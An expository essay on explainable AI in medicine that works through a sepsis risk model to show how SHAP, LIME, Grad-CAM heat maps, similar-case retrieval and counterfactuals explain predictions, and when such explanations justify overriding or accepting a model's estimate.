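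log-odds = −6.07 + 0.60 × lactate + 0.0175 × heart rate + 0.02 × age + 0.40 if someone has ordered a culture

The patient is 55, with a lactate of 3.0 mmol/L, a heart rate of 110 and a blood culture on order. The formula gives log-odds of −0.85, which is a probability of 30%.

Heart rate contributes 1.9 to this sum, more than anything else, but a healthy heart rate of 70 would still contribute 1.2, so the terms don't by themselves explain why the estimate is high. Comparing this patient with a more ordinary one is more useful. The ward's average risk is 10%, a log-odds of −2.20, so a suitable reference patient is one to whom the model gives exactly that risk.

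| Input | This patient | Reference patient | Weight | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | +0.90 |
| Heart rate | 110 | 90 | 0.0175 | +0.35 |
| Blood culture already ordered | Yes | No | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| Age | 55 | 70 | 0.02 | −0.30 |
| **Total** | | | | **+1.35** |

The shares add up to the change in log-odds from −2.20 to −0.85. Lactate has the largest share, 0.90, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Age has a negative share because this patient is younger than the reference patient.

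A points score is the same kind of sum with the weights rounded. If one point stood for 0.3 of log-odds, this patient would get 3 points for lactate, 1 for heart rate, 1 for the culture and −1 for age. The total of 4 corresponds to a risk of 27% instead of 30%. An additive model is more flexible than a logistic regression because it replaces each weight with a curve, so a very low temperature and a very high one can both raise the risk. The reader still only has to look up a value on each curve and add the values.

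A clinician can read the sum but cannot tell from it whether the weights are right. The weights also depend on which other inputs the developers included. If they removed heart rate from this model and retrained it, lactate's weight would probably increase somewhat, because the two tend to rise together.

### Sharing out the prediction of a more complicated model

In a random forest or a neural network, the effect of lactate can depend on the heart rate, so lactate has no fixed weight. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a method called SHAP for dividing up such a prediction. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. The share of input i is

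φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the others are unknown. The second bracket is the change in the output when input i joins the group. The fraction weights these changes so that the result is an average over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

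For the logistic model in log-odds, each input's contribution is the same whatever order the inputs are revealed in. Lactate always adds 0.90, and the Shapley values are the shares in the table. On the probability scale, the contributions depend on the order. Revealing lactate first raises the predicted risk by 11.5 points, from 10% to 21.5%, while revealing it last raises the risk by 15.2 points, from 14.8% to 30%. Averaged over all 24 orders, the contributions are 13.3 points for lactate, 6.0 for the culture, 5.2 for heart rate and −4.5 for age, which add up to the 20 points between 10% and 30%. The inputs keep their ranking here, but *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) gives an example in which switching from log-odds to probability changes which inputs rank highest.

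SHAP compares the model's output for the patient with its average output over a background group. The developers choose this group, often a sample of the training data. If every patient in the group had a blood culture on order, the order would not distinguish this patient from the others, and its share would be zero. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data like this rarely has a neutral reference point.

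Even "the ward average" is ambiguous. If half the patients on the ward had a 2% risk and half had 18%, the average risk would be 10%, but the average log-odds would correspond to a risk of about 6%, which is where a SHAP calculation in log-odds would start. The table avoids this problem by using a single reference patient with a risk of exactly 10%.

Developers using SHAP also have to decide how to fill in inputs treated as unknown. Suppose the record holds two lactate readings that always agree, one from the laboratory and one from a bedside machine, and the model uses only the laboratory reading. One version of SHAP fills in unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, and gives the laboratory reading the full 0.90 and the bedside reading nothing. Another version infers the unknown inputs from the known ones. Since each reading can be inferred from the other, both get 0.45, even though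 the model never used the bedside reading. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends the first version for finding out why a model made a prediction, and the second for some kinds of scientific discovery. A clinician who wants to know what evidence the model used therefore needs the first version.

Computing time is a further problem for large models. With n inputs, an exact calculation needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups for each input, which is 8 groups for four inputs but more than 500 million for thirty. Unless the model's structure allows a shortcut, software therefore works from samples, and the answer can change from one run to the next. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reran SHAP on several kinds of model and four datasets, one of them about diabetes. In one lending example, two runs on the same model and applicant gave entirely different top three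 inputs. Rankings also shifted for predictions the model made with high confidence.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Grouping numerical inputs into three ranges moved a typical SHAP explanation by about 5% of its total, even when the prediction hardly changed. The shift reordered inputs in the middle of the list, but those at the top stayed in place.

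LIME, the method from the HIV project, runs the original model on many altered versions of the patient's data. It then fits a simpler model to those predictions, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the real patient. The result depends on how widely the altered versions vary, and the simpler model's feature weights need not add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular way of weighting the altered versions turns this procedure into SHAP.

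Researchers can check SHAP and LIME on a model whose workings they already know. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) does this with a readable model of heart disease, comparing each method's overall ranking of the inputs with the model's true ranking. SHAP put about 86% of pairs of inputs in the right order with 25 samples, and about 94% with 500. LIME stayed at about 81% however many samples it had, and its top ten inputs included only about six of the true top ten.

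Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, object in principle to adding explanations to an opaque model. They argue that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the opaque version, and that any other explanation must be unfaithful or, at best, of unknown faithfulness. This seems too strong, because the four shares for the sepsis patient are exactly right about that patient, even though they leave out nearly everything about how the model treats others. But the point about unknown faithfulness is fair, because a clinician looking at a SHAP chart for a large model can't tell whether another run would have produced the same chart.

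### Why the shares are not causes

The shares describe how the model calculated its estimate, not what is making the patient ill. For example, a blood culture order raises the estimate because, in past records, staff tended to order cultures for patients they were already worried about. Cancelling the order would lower this patient's estimate from 30% to 22% without changing how ill the patient is.

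As with homelessness in the HIV tool, lactate's share of +0.90 does not show how much lowering lactate would help the patient. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference. Treating those associations as causal requires assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers rarely state these assumptions, which are true even less often.

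The shares also add up when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the laboratory mixed up two samples and this patient's lactate was really 1.5. The model should then have given 14.8%, just below the treatment threshold. The screen would still show 30%, with lactate at +0.90 and all four shares adding up to 1.35. The shares would also add up if every input were correct but the model had learned a weight for lactate twice as large as it should be. SHAP constructs the shares to sum to the prediction, so their doing so is no evidence that the prediction is right.

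### How a heat map is made

For images, the share of a single pixel would mean little to a radiologist, so developers usually show a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions that most affected the prediction. Grad-CAM is a common way to make one. It works on a convolutional neural network, which passes the image through many layers. A late layer holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, and each grid has high values wherever the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM then takes three steps:

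1. For the diagnosis in question, it calculates how much the network's score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly, and averages this over the grid. This gives grid k a weight, αₖ.
2. It multiplies each grid Fₖ by its weight and adds the grids together, giving Σ αₖFₖ at each position.
3. It sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the original image.

The map shows which regions raised the score for this diagnosis, but not what the network detected there, because the second step adds all the patterns into one number. Suppose one grid responds to fluid in the lung and another to the wires of a heart monitor. A spot where the fluid grid has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5 gets a total of 2, and so does a spot where the wire grid has a value of 2 and a weight of 1. The two spots have the same colour on the map, although only the first is a reason to believe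 the diagnosis. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the base of a lung will probably assume that the network detected whatever they see there.

The third step loses information too. A region that counted against the diagnosis looks the same as a region that made no difference.

*MedicalPatchNet* presents a chest X-ray network that cuts the image into patches, scores each patch separately, and combines the scores. A map of the patch scores therefore shows the actual calculation, and no separate heat map is needed. The network ranked images almost as well as a standard one. When one image showed a condition and another did not, it scored the image with the condition higher 90.7% of the time, averaged over ten conditions, compared with 90.8% for the standard network. Over fourteen conditions, the figures were 90.2% and 91.1%. But because it scores each patch separately, the network cannot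 make comparisons across distant parts of the image, such as comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest. Its map, though faithful, also shows only where the evidence was.

### Testing heat maps

If a heat map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and they trained other networks on images with shuffled labels. Grad-CAM passed both tests because its maps changed. Two related methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because they produced nearly the same maps from a randomized network as from a trained one. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without having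 learned what they are.

Some other methods gave maps that had changed numerically but still looked convincing. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. They concluded that looking at a map is a poor way to judge it. Yet *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of explanations for mammography and found that five had assessed the explanations only by whether they looked plausible.

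A heat map can pass these tests because it depends on the network's training, and still miss the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group marked the point that best represented it. A method scored a hit if the hottest point on its map fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists', and 66% lower for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network ranked an image with a device above one without in about 97% of pairs, yet the hottest point landed on a device only 36% of the time.

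Later work has found the same gap in other kinds of scan. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell three types of brain tumour apart on MRI (*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*). The network was right 93.6% of the time, but the hottest point of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 27% of images, and in only 7% of images of pituitary tumours.

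A miss like this means either that the map misrepresents what the network used, or that it correctly shows the network using something other than the tumour. The second is plausible here, because earlier research had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be partly predicted from the rest of the image, such as which slice of the brain it shows. In that case, the miss would be a valuable warning. A hit is ambiguous too, since a map can highlight the tumour while the network relies mainly on something else.

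To separate these possibilities, researchers need to test whether the map is faithful. They usually do this by deletion, removing the regions the map marks as most important and seeing how quickly the network's confidence falls. If it falls no faster than when they remove random regions, the map does not show what the network was using.

Unfortunately, the result depends on how a region is removed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven heat-map methods on breast MRI in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. When they blacked out the marked regions, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, hardly better than the 0.355 for random removal (lower is better). When they made the network skip those regions, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random removal 0.512. Blacking out probably gave a smaller gap because an image with black squares looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence collapses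 whichever squares are missing. The network was right only 57% of the time, and the methods might rank differently on a better one, but there is no obvious reason why the problem with black squares would go away.

Akter and colleagues retrained their network so that its maps would stay consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The maps became better at finding tumours, with the share of hits rising from 27% to 36%. It is not clear that they also became better descriptions of the network, because scores improved on one of three faithfulness tests, got worse on another and did not change on the third.

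Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, combined several of these tests on 1,345 mammogram views that contained a known cancer. Dense breast tissue appears white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of less dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones. About half of this gap came from differences in the cancers and images, particularly that dense breasts more often had clusters of tiny calcium specks, which were harder for all the methods to locate. After adjustment for these differences, Grad-CAM still missed about 8 more cancers per 100 in dense breasts, though this could be chance given how many comparisons Jaheen made.

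Nearly all of Jaheen's maps passed a deletion test, so they did reflect what the networks used. When Jaheen erased the cancer from the image, the networks' scores changed less for dense breasts, which means the networks relied less on the cancer in those breasts. At least part of the failure therefore lay with the networks, and the maps revealed it. A radiologist with only one patient's map could not know this, because discovering it took outlines of more than a thousand known cancers.

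### Similar patients and counterfactuals

Retrieval systems explain a prediction by example, showing the clinician similar past patients and what happened to them. The system turns each patient's data into a list of numbers, usually the values in a late layer of the network, and finds the past patients whose lists are closest to the current patient's. *From Explainability to Action* (2025) calls this highly intuitive for people with clinical training, although the hospital doctors Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed were less keen on it when time was short.

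Similar cases show a clinician what happened to patients like this one, but "like" can be defined in different ways. For example, two past patients might both match the sepsis patient in age and in having a culture on order. One had a lactate of 3.0 and a heart rate of 100, and the other had a lactate of 1.5 and a heart rate of 109. The second is much closer in raw units, because the heart rate differs from the sepsis patient's by only 1 beat and the lactate by only 1.5. But the model's predicted risk would be 26% for the first patient and 15% for the second. A system that measures distance in raw units would therefore show the clinician the second patient, whose predicted risk is quite different from the sepsis patient's.

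A few similar cases are also weak evidence about risk. If five similar patients each had a 30% risk of sepsis, there would be a 17% chance that none of them developed it and a 16% chance that three or more did, so luck alone could reassure or alarm the clinician.

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For the sepsis patient, the obvious change to look for is one that brings the estimate below the 15% threshold. A lactate of 1.5 would lower it to 14.8%. An age of 10, a heart rate of 59, or a lactate of 2.1 with no culture on order would also bring it below the threshold. All four are correct counterfactuals for the same prediction. To determine which change is smallest, the developers have to decide how many beats per minute count as much as one unit of lactate. They also need to rule out changes that make no sense, such as making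 the patient 45 years younger.

Unlike a list of shares, a counterfactual directly shows how close the patient is to the threshold and which inputs could take them across it. But it includes only the inputs that change, and it is even easier to mistake for medical advice. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) includes this example from a set of explanations that ten clinicians reviewed: "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%." A model that has learned only associations supports only the claim that the model would give a lower estimate for a patient whose record showed lower cholesterol. Similarly, a drug that slowed the sepsis patient's heart to 59 beats a minute would bring the model's estimate below the threshold without treating any infection.

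### Why two methods can give different reasons

Different explanation methods, applied to the same prediction from the same model, often give different reasons for it. Krishna and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the typical correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

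This can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. The table gives three correct descriptions of the logistic model's 30% prediction for the sepsis patient, all in log-odds.

| Input | Compared with the reference patient | Compared with a value of zero | Effect of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.90 | +1.80 | +0.60 |
| Heart rate | +0.35 | +1.93 | +0.0175 |
| Blood culture already ordered | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
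| Age | −0.30 | +1.10 | +0.02 |

Lactate ranks first in two columns and heart rate in the other. Age lowers the estimate when the patient is compared with a 70-year-old and raises it when the patient is compared with a newborn. A heart rate of zero is an absurd reference for a living patient, but Sarpong and Commey note that many programs use all zeros as the reference. Their central claim is that every attribution method depends on choices like these, so the question of which of two explanations is correct usually has no answer until someone specifies the comparison.

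That is true of the three columns, but not of every disagreement. If two runs of SHAP differ because each used a small sample, at least one is a poor estimate of the value it was meant to calculate. A heat map that stays the same after someone scrambles the network is a bad explanation of that network. A clinician who sees two conflicting lists can't tell whether they answer different questions or one of them is wrong. It would help if the screen showed what the comparison was, for example "compared with an average patient on this ward".

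In interviews with intensive-care staff, Rahman and colleagues tested how clinicians react to such a conflict. They showed each participant a prototype of a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. For each of two patients, the screen showed two lists of the three main factors behind the alert, each from a different explanation method. For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the hospital's ordinary alarm, but the other method's list did not include it. For the second patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

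The disagreement did not bother most participants, as long as the alert was right. Twelve of the 14 treated the factors as a prompt to review the patient, and weighed them alongside everything else they knew. A senior doctor said different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was going on. Three participants were more wary of ambiguous factors, and one of them said information out of context could make him less certain.

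This attitude is sensible when an alert is correct, since the nurse would go to the bedside after seeing either list. But participants saw only correct alerts, so they never saw a bad explanation that was a sign of a bad prediction. Some also judged the lists by how well they matched their own view. One senior doctor preferred the second method because it "fits with my ground truth". That is a reasonable test of whether a list makes medical sense, but it can't show which list better describes the model, because the more faithful list would look wrong if the model had raised the alert for a bad reason.

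## What must an explanation show to support overriding a prediction or accepting it?

If the clinician's evidence and the model's are independent, the sepsis patient's combined risk is 17%, just above the 15% at which treatment becomes worthwhile. An explanation matters to the decision if it gives the clinician good reason to lower that figure below 15% or to leave it unchanged. Many facts about a prediction do neither. Suppose the record lists the patient's age as 55, but the patient is 50. Correcting the age lowers the model's estimate from 30% to 28% and the combined risk from 17% to 16%, so the clinician should still treat.

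Five discoveries can justify an override:

- An input is wrong.
- The clinician knows a decisive fact that the model never received.
- The prediction depends on an input that reflects past care and not illness.
- The patient is unlike the patients in the training data.
- The model relied on an artefact, a feature of the data that has nothing to do with the disease.

Each of these is a reason to give the model's estimate less weight, not evidence that the patient is well. A clinician who discounts the estimate must rely on the remaining evidence, which may still indicate a risk worth treating.

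### Wrong inputs and missing facts

Suppose the lactate of 3.0 came from a faulty sample, for example because the laboratory processed it too late. Lactate added 0.90 to the model's log-odds. Removing that lowers the model's estimate to about 15%. Combining this with the clinician's 5% gives about 8%, so the clinician should hold off for now.

This is provisional because nobody knows the patient's real lactate, so the first step after a faulty sample is to take another. Removing lactate's share amounts to assuming that the value is 1.5, as in the reference patient. If a repeat test gave 4.0, the model's estimate would be 44%. Under the same assumptions as before, any repeat result above about 2.8 would bring the combined risk back over 15%.

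The explanation helps here by showing the clinician which input to check first. A plain list of the inputs, with their values and times, could also have exposed the error, but it would not have shown that lactate mattered more than age. Once the clinician has found the error, correcting the record and rerunning the model is better than subtracting lactate's share, because the new estimate does not depend on the explanation being faithful. If a SHAP chart gave lactate a share of 0.90 when its true share was only 0.10, subtracting the true share would leave the combined risk at 16%, and treatment would still be worthwhile. A clinician who subtracted 0.90 would withhold it.

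Now suppose the lactate is correct, but the patient had an epileptic seizure an hour ago. A seizure can temporarily raise both lactate and heart rate without any infection. The model has no input for seizures, so both measurements raised its estimate as usual. Removing their shares lowers the estimate to 11%, or about 6% once combined with the clinician's view. A feature attribution cannot reveal the seizure, because it only divides the prediction among the model's inputs. But a clinician who knows about the seizure can use the attribution to see that it accounts for most of what made the estimate high.

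Clinicians nearly always know something the model lacks, such as that the patient looks comfortable, but they have already used it to reach their 5%, so the odds calculation already gives it weight. Counting it again as a reason to override would be a mistake. A missing fact justifies going further only if it is decisive, meaning that it explains away what raised the model's estimate, as the seizure does, or would settle the question by itself. Clinicians can easily persuade themselves that a fact is decisive after seeing an unwelcome number. One safeguard is to ask whether they would have called it decisive before they saw the model's estimate.

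### Inputs that reflect past care

The blood culture order contributes 0.40 to the sepsis patient's log-odds. Without it, the model's estimate is 22% and the combined risk is 12%, which is below the threshold. Removing this contribution makes sense if the order only reflects the team's own suspicion, which the clinician has already taken into account. The calculation is the same as for evidence that the clinician and the model both use.

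But if a colleague ordered the culture overnight after seeing the patient shivering violently, and the clinician did not know this, the order reflects real evidence and should count. An explanation can prompt the clinician to ask who ordered the culture and why, but the clinician has to get the answer from the colleague or the notes.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of this problem. In a mid-1990s project, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, they gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

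Another system in the comparison produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home because of good results that depended on admitting them.

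The team reasoned that if the rules contained the pattern that asthma lowered the risk, the neural networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the networks, but they had no way of knowing what else needed fixing. They therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same pattern, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

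Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, and its readable curves showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Nobody had noticed the last two patterns in the 1990s. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), a conference abstract, the researchers say they believe the old neural network had also learned about chest pain and heart disease. The earlier worry about what else the network had learned therefore seems justified.

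Suppose a clinician wants to admit an asthmatic patient with pneumonia, but a model like this predicts a low risk and the explanation shows that asthma lowered it. The clinician has a strong reason to override the estimate, which is low partly because earlier patients with asthma received the care now in question. Overriding it here leads to more treatment. Removing asthma's contribution would still leave the estimate too low because, according to Caruana and colleagues, asthmatic patients have a much higher risk than others if they are not hospitalized.

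Doctors could spot the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. Other patterns created by past care are harder to notice because they match what doctors expect. In the same pneumonia model, patients without a blood urea result had a lower risk, apparently because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. Inputs like these work well as long as people behave the same way, so a hospital that checked the model's calibration would find nothing wrong. But staff learn little from a priest's visit if they already believe the patient is dying.

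Removing an input's share from a prediction only approximates what a model trained without that input would predict, because retraining changes the weights of correlated inputs. Staff tend to order cultures for patients with abnormal results, so a sepsis model trained without the culture order would probably assign some of the order's 0.40 to lactate and heart rate. If it assigned more than about 65% of the 0.40 to them for this patient, the combined risk would stay above 15% and the clinician should treat. The 12% is therefore rough, and a clinician with a result this close to the threshold should look for more evidence if there is time.

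### Unfamiliar patients and artefacts

A model will produce an estimate even for a patient unlike anyone in its training data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because staff entered zero for any rate they considered normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered a true rate of 90, the model would be extrapolating from patients whose hearts were beating dangerously slowly or fast.

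The same model's curve for age fell after 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect that this drop was not real, because very few patients were over 95. A feature attribution for a patient of 103 would include a contribution from age based on only a handful of people, but it would look the same as any other contribution. To recognise when a patient is unlike those the model was trained on, the clinician needs to know who was in the training data, which explanations of single predictions usually omit.

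Artefacts are sometimes easier to find in images. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease very accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data to see what they learned. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 X-rays without it came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore tell the two groups apart by any consistent difference between the sources, even one unrelated to the lungs. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three worked, explains that data like these allow a system to "just learn to recognize datasets".

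On new images from the same two sources, the network ranked a COVID-19 image above a negative one in about 99% of pairs. On images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, it did so in 76%. Guessing would give 50%, so the network lost about half its advantage over chance.

Heat maps showed part of the reason. They often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which had a different style in each source. DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the maps were right by editing the X-rays. When they replaced the letter on one COVID-19 image with the letter from a negative image, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of nearly 280 (a drop of 5.63 in log-odds). Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

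A radiologist who sees a heat map centred on a letter in the corner of an X-ray has good reason to disregard the prediction, but still has to read the lungs themselves to judge whether the patient has COVID-19. A heat map centred on the lungs is less informative, because the model may still be relying on an artefact that isn't confined to one part of the image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that a network can use the contrast and sharpness of the whole X-ray as a shortcut, which no bright spot on a heat map would reveal.

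These networks probably did little harm. DeGrave, quoted in Imaging Technology News, thought it safe to assume that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because hospitals had laboratory tests for the virus.

### What supports accepting the prediction

An explanation supports accepting a prediction when it points the clinician to a finding they had missed, can check, and have independent reason to think matters. The sepsis patient's lactate would qualify if the clinician had not seen the result, the laboratory confirmed it, and the clinician already knew that lactate often rises in severe infection. The model's evidence would then be new to the clinician, so the combined risk would stay at 17%. If they had already taken the heart rate and age into account, the risk would be 16%, because those two shares nearly cancel out, and treatment would still be justified.

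If the clinician had instead already seen the lactate and allowed for it in their 5%, it is shared evidence, and the combined risk is about 8%, the same as if the sample had been faulty. The same line on the screen, giving lactate a share of +0.90, can therefore support treating or waiting, depending on whether the clinician's estimate already included the lactate.

| What the clinician finds out | Model's estimate | Combined risk | Treat? |
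|---|---|---|---|
| The lactate is real and new to them | 30% | 17% | Yes |
| The lactate is real, but they had already allowed for it | 30% | 8% | No |
| The lactate came from a faulty sample | 15% | 8% | No |
| The lactate is real and new, but the culture order only echoes the team's suspicion | 22% | 12% | No |

The last row shows that a missed finding is not always enough to justify treatment. The finding raises the risk from 5% to 12%, so the clinician should worry more than before, but the risk is still not high enough to treat.

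The clinician needs to be able to check a finding because it may be a mistake in the record. They also need a reason from outside the model to think the finding matters, because it may be a trace of past care or an artefact. This second requirement means that clinicians may disregard a genuine warning sign that a model has picked up but medicine does not yet know about, since they could not tell it from a spurious one. The evidence for such a sign has to come from studies of many patients.

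A prediction can also be right when its explanation contains no persuasive finding. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study of heart attacks, most of the risk that doctors missed came from many small signs adding up. Twenty inputs that each added 0.07 to the log-odds would raise an estimate from 10% to about 31%, though none would look important on its own. A clinician who insisted on one convincing reason would wrongly reject this estimate. When the explanation shows neither a flaw nor a missed finding, the clinician still has to weigh the model's estimate against their own, and the most important evidence is how well the model has predicted for similar patients.

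An explanation's faithfulness to the model matters more for overriding a prediction than for accepting it. If the explanation highlights a raised lactate and the result is real, the clinician has learned something about the patient, even if the model barely used it. But to discount a prediction because of a faulty lactate result or a letter on an X-ray, the clinician needs to know that the model relied on it.

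### Why a plausible explanation proves little

A match between the model's reasons and a clinician's own beliefs is weak evidence that the prediction is right, because wrong predictions usually come with plausible reasons too. When the laboratory mixes up two samples, the sepsis model still lists a high lactate and a fast heart rate, which a doctor would expect to see. Some of the intensive-care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed nevertheless used this simpler test.

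Suppose a model gives yes-or-no predictions, and its explanations look sensible for 90% of correct predictions and 80% of incorrect ones. A clinician who thought there was a 67% chance that a prediction was correct should raise this only to 69% after seeing a sensible explanation, but lower it to 50% after seeing a strange one. A strange explanation is therefore more informative, but only about one prediction in eight here has a strange explanation.

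Clinicians have two further reasons to discount a match between a model's explanation and their own reasoning. First, models learn from clinicians' records, including their decisions about whom to test and treat, so a model can reproduce a common mistake along with familiar-sounding reasons for it. Second, the clinician has often already used the familiar reason, and then the match adds almost nothing.

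### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Its example is a maze. A person has to decide whether there is a way through, and an AI system answers yes. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system also draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. This check works whether or not the drawing reflects how the system found the route, so Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision.

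They contrast this with a system that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and highlights the words that most influenced the result. In their example, the system highlights praise for the special effects and wrongly classifies the review as favourable, although the critic ends by calling the film terrible. Even if the highlights accurately show what the system used, the reader would still have to read the whole review to find out whether the classification was right.

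Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, comparing people working with an AI system to the people alone and the system alone. In all five cases where they thought the explanation allowed verification, the combination did better than either alone. One of these tasks was a maze, and the others involved answering questions. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such benefit. In the remaining three, the combination did better than either alone, but so did people who saw only the prediction and a confidence score. The only clinical task in the table, choosing treatment for sepsis, was among the 21 that showed no benefit.

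This pattern may be suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the experiments' results had come out. They counted written reasons for answers about long texts as allowing verification in one experiment but not in another. Requiring the pair to outperform both the person and the system is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could help doctors catch some of a model's errors without making the pair better than the model alone.

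Fok and Weld include medical applications among the tasks where explanations do not let people verify a model's answer. This is true of the sepsis patient in one sense, because nobody at the bedside can verify that the risk is 30%, and even the outcome would not prove it. They recognise this difficulty and recommend judging reliance by whether the person or the model was more likely to be right given the information available, rather than by what happened afterwards.

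But the clinician can verify some of what the estimate depends on, by repeating the lactate or asking about the culture. Fok and Weld accept that partial checks can help, and suggest that a drawing of 90% of the route through a maze would probably be useful. A repeat lactate is a much weaker check, because many patients with a raised lactate do not have sepsis, but its result could still determine whether the combined risk is above or below the treatment threshold. Their claim is therefore too strict for clinical work, where an explanation can be useful if it leads to a check that might change the decision, even when nothing can confirm the prediction itself.

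Some tasks in medical imaging are closer to the maze. If a tool marks a hairline fracture that the radiologist overlooked, the radiologist can look again and see the break. If there is no break at the marked spot, the bone may still be fractured elsewhere, just as a maze may have a way out even if the suggested route hits a wall.

Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations so rarely expose errors. The system may be wrong for a reason that looks credible, as with the film review. It may also be right although its stated reason is bad, in which case the person may reject a correct answer. In their example, a lung cancer detector highlights something outside the lung. That should worry the doctor, but the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to read the scan from the beginning and the explanation saves no time, though it prevents misplaced trust.

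### Does validation matter more?

Some philosophers and doctors think hospitals should care less about explanations and more about validation, which means testing how well a model works on patients it was not trained on. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism and associates it with the philosopher Alex John London and with Durán and Jongsma. Reliabilists argue that doctors already prescribe drugs that work in ways nobody fully understands, provided there is good evidence of benefit, so they should be willing to use an opaque model on the same terms.

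Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that an algorithm's reliability gives doctors a reason to believe its results, even if nobody can follow how it reached them. They add that a justified belief alone does not justify acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but think this gap between belief and action still gives reasons for fear. For the sepsis patient, a reliable model might justify believing that the risk is 30%, but not that 15% is the right treatment threshold.

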